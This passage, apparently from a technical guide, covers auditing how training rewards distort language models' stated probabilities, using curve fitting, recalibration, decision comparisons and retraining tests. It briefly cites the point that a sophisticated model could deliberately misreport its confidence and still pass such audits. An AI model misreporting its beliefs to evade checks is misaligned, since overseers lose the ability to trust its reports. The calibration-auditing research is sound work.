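Other distortions make the relationship between p and the best report nonlinear, so a fitted slope depends on which values of p are tested. For the squashed reward whose best report is 76% at p = 0.9, a line fitted to the best reports has a slope of about 0.52 when p runs from 10% to 90% in steps of 10 points. Adding questions at 1% and 99% raises the slope to 0.59. A tester should therefore compare a model's reports with the predicted curve over the same values of p, not with a single slope.

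Reports of 0% and 100% have infinite log-odds, and replacing them with 1% and 99%, or 0.1% and 99.9%, can greatly change the slope. It is better to count them separately and fit the line to the other reports.

When p is unknown, one can reverse the regression and predict outcomes from reports. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) uses this "linear in log-odds" model as a calibration curve for judgments about whether cells are abnormal, and to recalibrate AI output. The slope then has the opposite meaning, so reports pulled halfway to the center (b = 0.5) give a slope of 2. Random variation in the reports lowers the reversed slope, so a model whose reports are only noisy can look overconfident.

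A slope somewhat different from 1 is not by itself evidence that the reward caused the difference. *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models* (2026) fits a similar line to the logarithms of probabilities that models state after seeing evidence. Across models and datasets, the slope was 1.163 ± 0.084, against a reference of 1.

A change in the spread of reports on ordinary questions does not reveal a distortion either. In Turtel and colleagues' comparison of five rules, the trained models gave far more low forecasts than the starting model. But most of the test events did not happen, so honest forecasts should also have been low.

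### What recalibration can repair

If each value of p leads to a different report, a developer can learn how the model maps p to its report and reverse the mapping. For example, if a model states 76% exactly when p is 0.9, software can convert 76% back to 90%, and the user gets the same information an honest report would have given. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) makes this argument for AI agents that pass probabilities to one another, and shows that recalibration recovers the original message whenever the distortion is invertible. In some of its experiments, an agent's report also shifted toward the previous agent's report. A correction that used both reports recovered nearly all of the lost performance. By the same logic, a developer whose model distorts its reports differently in medicine and mathematics would need a separate correction for each.

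However, no correction can recover the separate values of p that bunching has merged. For example, a Brier penalty capped at 0.5 can teach a model to state 100% whenever p is above 0.5. If p is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the best a developer can do is replace every 100% with 75%. The resulting reports are calibrated, but their Brier score is 0.021 worse than that of honest reports.

The usual correction formula adjusts a probability's log-odds with a slope and an intercept, so it can't change a report of exactly 1, whose log-odds are infinite. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) applies this correction to the word predictions of 45 public models, fitting it on half of the texts and testing it on the other half. It leaves any probability stored as exactly 1 unchanged.

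Rounding can turn a reversible distortion into a lossy one. Under the squashed reward, values of p from 0.4 to 0.6 all have best reports between 45% and 55%, so a model that writes only multiples of ten would state 50% for all of them.

AUROC helps distinguish a strictly increasing distortion from bunching on real questions, because the first keeps the reports in the same order while bunching creates ties.

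### Comparing reports with other signs of confidence

Urns and tables of cases are unlike most of what a model does. On the model's real task, a developer can compare its stated confidence with some other sign of how sure it is.

One option is to sample many answers to the same question and count how often they agree. This works only when the model's uncertainty shows up as different answers. A sensible model answers "red" every time it is asked about the urn with 90 red balls, so agreement is 100% even though p is 0.9. A model can also make the same mistake consistently.

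Stated confidence can also be compared with token probability, the probability that the model assigns to the answer it gave. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compares the two on the same questions. Average stated confidence was 25 to 60 points higher than average token probability, and 60 to 78 points higher than accuracy. For Gemma-3-4B, which answered only 15.7% correctly, ECE was 0.78 for stated confidence and 0.50 for token probability. Both measures were far too high, so the gap between them doesn't show that the model should have reported its token probability.

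A third option is to train a probe on the model's internal activations. A probe can reveal information missing from the stated confidence, as the one trained on Llama-3-8B's trivia answers did to a small extent. But developers train probes on graded answers. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this brings in outside information, so the probe's output isn't simply the model's own belief.

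Pairwise comparisons measure confidence without asking the model for a number. *Language Models Prefer What They Know* (2025) asks a model which of two questions it is more confident about, then turns many such choices into scores, much as chess ratings are calculated from individual games. This improved confidence estimates for five leading models. An auditor could use the scores to check whether a model that states 100% for several answers is more confident in some than others, but not whether a stated 76% should have been 90%.

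### Choices between bets

Decisions with stated penalties can be placed on a probability scale. Sun and colleagues asked models to make the same yes-or-no decision nine times, varying the penalties for the two kinds of mistake so that "yes" was the right choice only above a probability of 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. If a model says yes in the versions up to 70% and no from 80% onward, its choices imply a probability between 70% and 80%.

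This works only if a model's choices switch once. GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning had a single switch point in every case. Llama 4 had one in 56% of the cases with five features, and Qwen 3.6 without reasoning had one in fewer than 45%. The more consistent models' implied probabilities were close to their stated ones.

Training can make a model's reported probabilities less consistent with its decisions. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B using GRPO, with a reward of 1 minus the squared gap between the model's reported probability and the true probability. This training did not use the model's decisions. The table shows how the model changed, with decision costs on a scale from 0 to 1.

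| Task | Squared error of reports | Agreement between report and separate decision | Decision cost, deciding separately | Decision cost, with its report in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic tables | −0.072 | +9.5 points | −0.031 | −0.046 |
| Hail forecasts | −0.130 | −16.4 points | −0.024 | −0.111 |
| Clinical notes | −0.089 | −3.8 points | −0.025 | −0.037 |

In the hail task, the reports became much more accurate, but the model's separate decisions hardly improved and agreed with the reports less often than before. An auditor who treated the decisions as the model's real belief would have wrongly concluded that training had distorted the reports. When reports and decisions disagree, an auditor can tell which is wrong only if p is known.

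For each of 500 cases in kidney-disease screening, Werewolf and the prediction of social science experiments, Smolin and Wilder asked nine models for a probability, two verbal or multiple-choice ratings and thirteen decisions. They then tested whether one hidden number per case could predict all sixteen answers. For the most capable models, this number predicted the answers well, and the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers together.

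That result is weaker evidence against distortion than it seems, because the statistical model fits the link between the hidden number and each decision separately, so a consistent pull toward 50% would barely lower the score. The fitted decision thresholds are more informative. Suppose the prompt tells a model to act whenever the probability is above 10%, but the model acts only on cases it rates at 24% or higher. Either it isn't following the instruction, or it writes 24% when it acts as if the probability were 10%. For the strongest model, all three of the researchers' framings (a stated threshold, stated costs and a bet) gave thresholds close to the instructed ones.

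Yamin and colleagues tested stated probabilities without assuming a particular objective for the model. If the stated probability reflects all the model's information about a patient's diagnosis, adding the model's decision should not improve predictions of that diagnosis. It did improve them in all sixteen combinations of four models and four medical tasks, reducing prediction error by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

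Bunching would produce this pattern, since a model that writes 100% whenever its confidence is above 50% can still decide differently at 60% and 95%. The test would not detect a reversible distortion, because a report of 76% identifies the same patients that 90% would have. Yamin and colleagues found the same dependence after recalibrating the reports, as expected if the reports were missing information.

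### Whether any measure shows the true belief

Choices and reports may agree because both reflect something other than p. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that a model's stated confidence was a much better predictor of whether it would later stand by its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right. This held for four models without reasoning and four with it. In Gemma 4, altering internal activity along a direction specific to stated confidence also changed how the model abstained. If a reward teaches a model to be bolder in general, its reports and choices could shift together, and comparing them would not reveal the distortion.

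The order of questions also matters. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), models state their confidence in a first phase with no option to abstain, so the later decision whether to abstain cannot influence the number. Yamin and colleagues ask for the probability and the decision in separate conversations for a similar reason.

None of these researchers claims to have found a model's true belief. Sun and colleagues say they do not assume that the number a model states is its true belief. Yamin and colleagues say that passing their tests is closer to failing to disprove the report than to proving it, and that a sufficiently sophisticated model could deliberately misreport and still pass. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

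Auditing a reward doesn't require answering this question. The tester has to show that the model's reports differ from a probability the tester controls, and that the difference changes when the reward does. Other measures of confidence are most useful for deciding where to look and for checking whether an effect found with urn problems also appears on real questions.

### Retraining with the suspected part changed

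The reports could still match the predicted curve by coincidence, since many causes pull reports toward 50% or push them toward 0% and 100%. The developer can test the suspected cause by training again without it, keeping the starting model, the questions and the number of steps the same. The developer also needs to watch the scale of the rewards, because removing a squashing function can make them larger, which weakens any KL penalty relative to them.

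Varying the suspected setting is a stronger test than removing it. Suppose reports jump to 100% and the developer suspects that a limit on the Brier penalty is the cause. With limits of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, the jump should occur near p = 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 respectively. Few other causes would make the jump move with the limit.

Each version needs several runs with different random seeds, because results can overlap between rewards, as they did for log and Brier in the comparison by Turtel and colleagues. With three runs for each of two rewards, every result for one reward will fall above every result for the other by chance one time in ten. Five runs each reduce that to one in 126. Testing three limits with three runs each is more efficient if the theory predicts their order, because the nine runs would fall into that order by chance only once in 1,680 times.

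Tan and colleagues came close to this kind of test with their ordered rewards, and so did Ye and colleagues, who did runs with and without dividing by the standard deviation.

Saved versions from earlier in training also help show where a distortion comes from. A distortion caused by the reward should grow as training continues, with reports moving from the starting model's habits toward the predicted curve, while one inherited from the starting model should shrink or stay the same.

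### Describing the scoring rule in the prompt

People gave about twice as many false reports of known probabilities when they could see what each report would earn. A model trained without any description of its reward might also give more false reports if given one. Developers sometimes include such a description, hoping to improve calibration.

Yamin and colleagues compared an ordinary request for a probability with one that began with a statement that the answer would be scored by squared error. They used 200 patients in each of the four medical tasks and asked every question five times. The table gives averages over the tasks, in percentage points.

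| Model | Spread of repeated answers to the ordinary prompt | Typical difference between the two prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 8.9 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 11.0 | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 9.7 | 21.8 |

Two independent answers differ more than each one varies around its own average. With a spread of 9.7 points, the typical difference would be 13.7 points even if the prompts had identical effects. By that standard, the first three models show no sign of reacting to the rule. Their differences are smaller than chance should produce, so the two columns may not be fully comparable. Llama 4 Scout did react, and if its answers were equally noisy under both prompts, the description shifted them by roughly 17 points.

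These figures don't show direction, so Llama's reports may have moved toward 50%, toward 0% or 100%, or toward 50% in some cases and away from it in others. The prompt only named the rule, whereas the students in Pittsburgh saw the chances of winning for each report.

Sun and colleagues described the scoring in more detail, giving the models the score for each outcome and telling them that honest reporting earns the most. Several models with reasoning switched on, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made no heavily penalized errors on the two simplest versions of the task. That rules out a large center bias in those models under this prompt, because reporting 76% for a probability of 88% would have led to a wrong decision at the 80% threshold. A small bias could have gone unnoticed. The experiment also doesn't measure the effect of the description, because every model saw it.

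Bets give some indirect evidence. The weaker models Smolin and Wilder tested often needed a higher probability to act when the prompt presented the action as a bet, even though the payoffs matched those in the other framings. The researchers note that risk aversion could explain this. The effect was largely absent in the strongest models.

A direct test is to give both the starting model and the trained model questions with known probabilities under four prompts: one that doesn't mention a score, one that names the scoring rule, one that lists what each report earns, and one that adds that honesty earns the most. If the trained model states 76% at p = 0.9 under every prompt, it learned the distortion in training. If it does so only when the prompt lists the payoffs, the prompt is the cause and changing the reward won't help.

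A useful fifth prompt describes the absolute-difference penalty, which favors certainty. If the model moves its report from 90% toward 100%, it is adjusting to the stated payoffs. If it stays at 90%, it either ignores the payoffs or reports honestly regardless of them, so its honest answers under the Brier description are weak evidence that the description helped.

### Matching signs to causes

Several causes leave similar marks, so each sign needs a check that would come out differently under the main alternatives.

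| Sign on questions with known p | Possible causes | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Slope below 1, centered on 50% | Concave squashing; random grading errors; discarding groups with identical grades | Compute the curve from the code; regrade a sample by hand; keep all groups |
| Slope above 1 | Division by the standard deviation; squashing of negative rewards; errors in combining evidence | Remove the division; try urns that need no inference |
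| Slope near 1, negative intercept | Extra weight on wrong answers | Compare the calibration penalties for right and wrong answers |
| Jump to 0% or 100% | A limit on large penalties; an improper linear reward | Vary the limit and see whether the jump moves |
| Reports level off before 0% and 100% | A cap on the highest reward; limits on displayed forecasts; grading errors | Read the raw replies; change the cap |
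| Inconsistent reports only near 0% and 100% | Clipping of c before scoring | Narrow the clipped zone |
| Spike at 50% over a range of p | Rounding; a default value in the parser; a reward that counts losses more than gains | Read the raw replies; ask for whole percentages |
| Gaps between a few favorite numbers | Habits of the starting model; a coarse scale; a strong KL penalty | Test the starting model; lower the penalty |
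| Distortion only when the prompt describes payoffs | Reaction to the description | Remove the description |
| Honest with urns, miscalibrated on the real task | Poor estimates of p; patterned grading errors; copying numbers from the prompt | Regrade real answers; use tables instead of stated odds |
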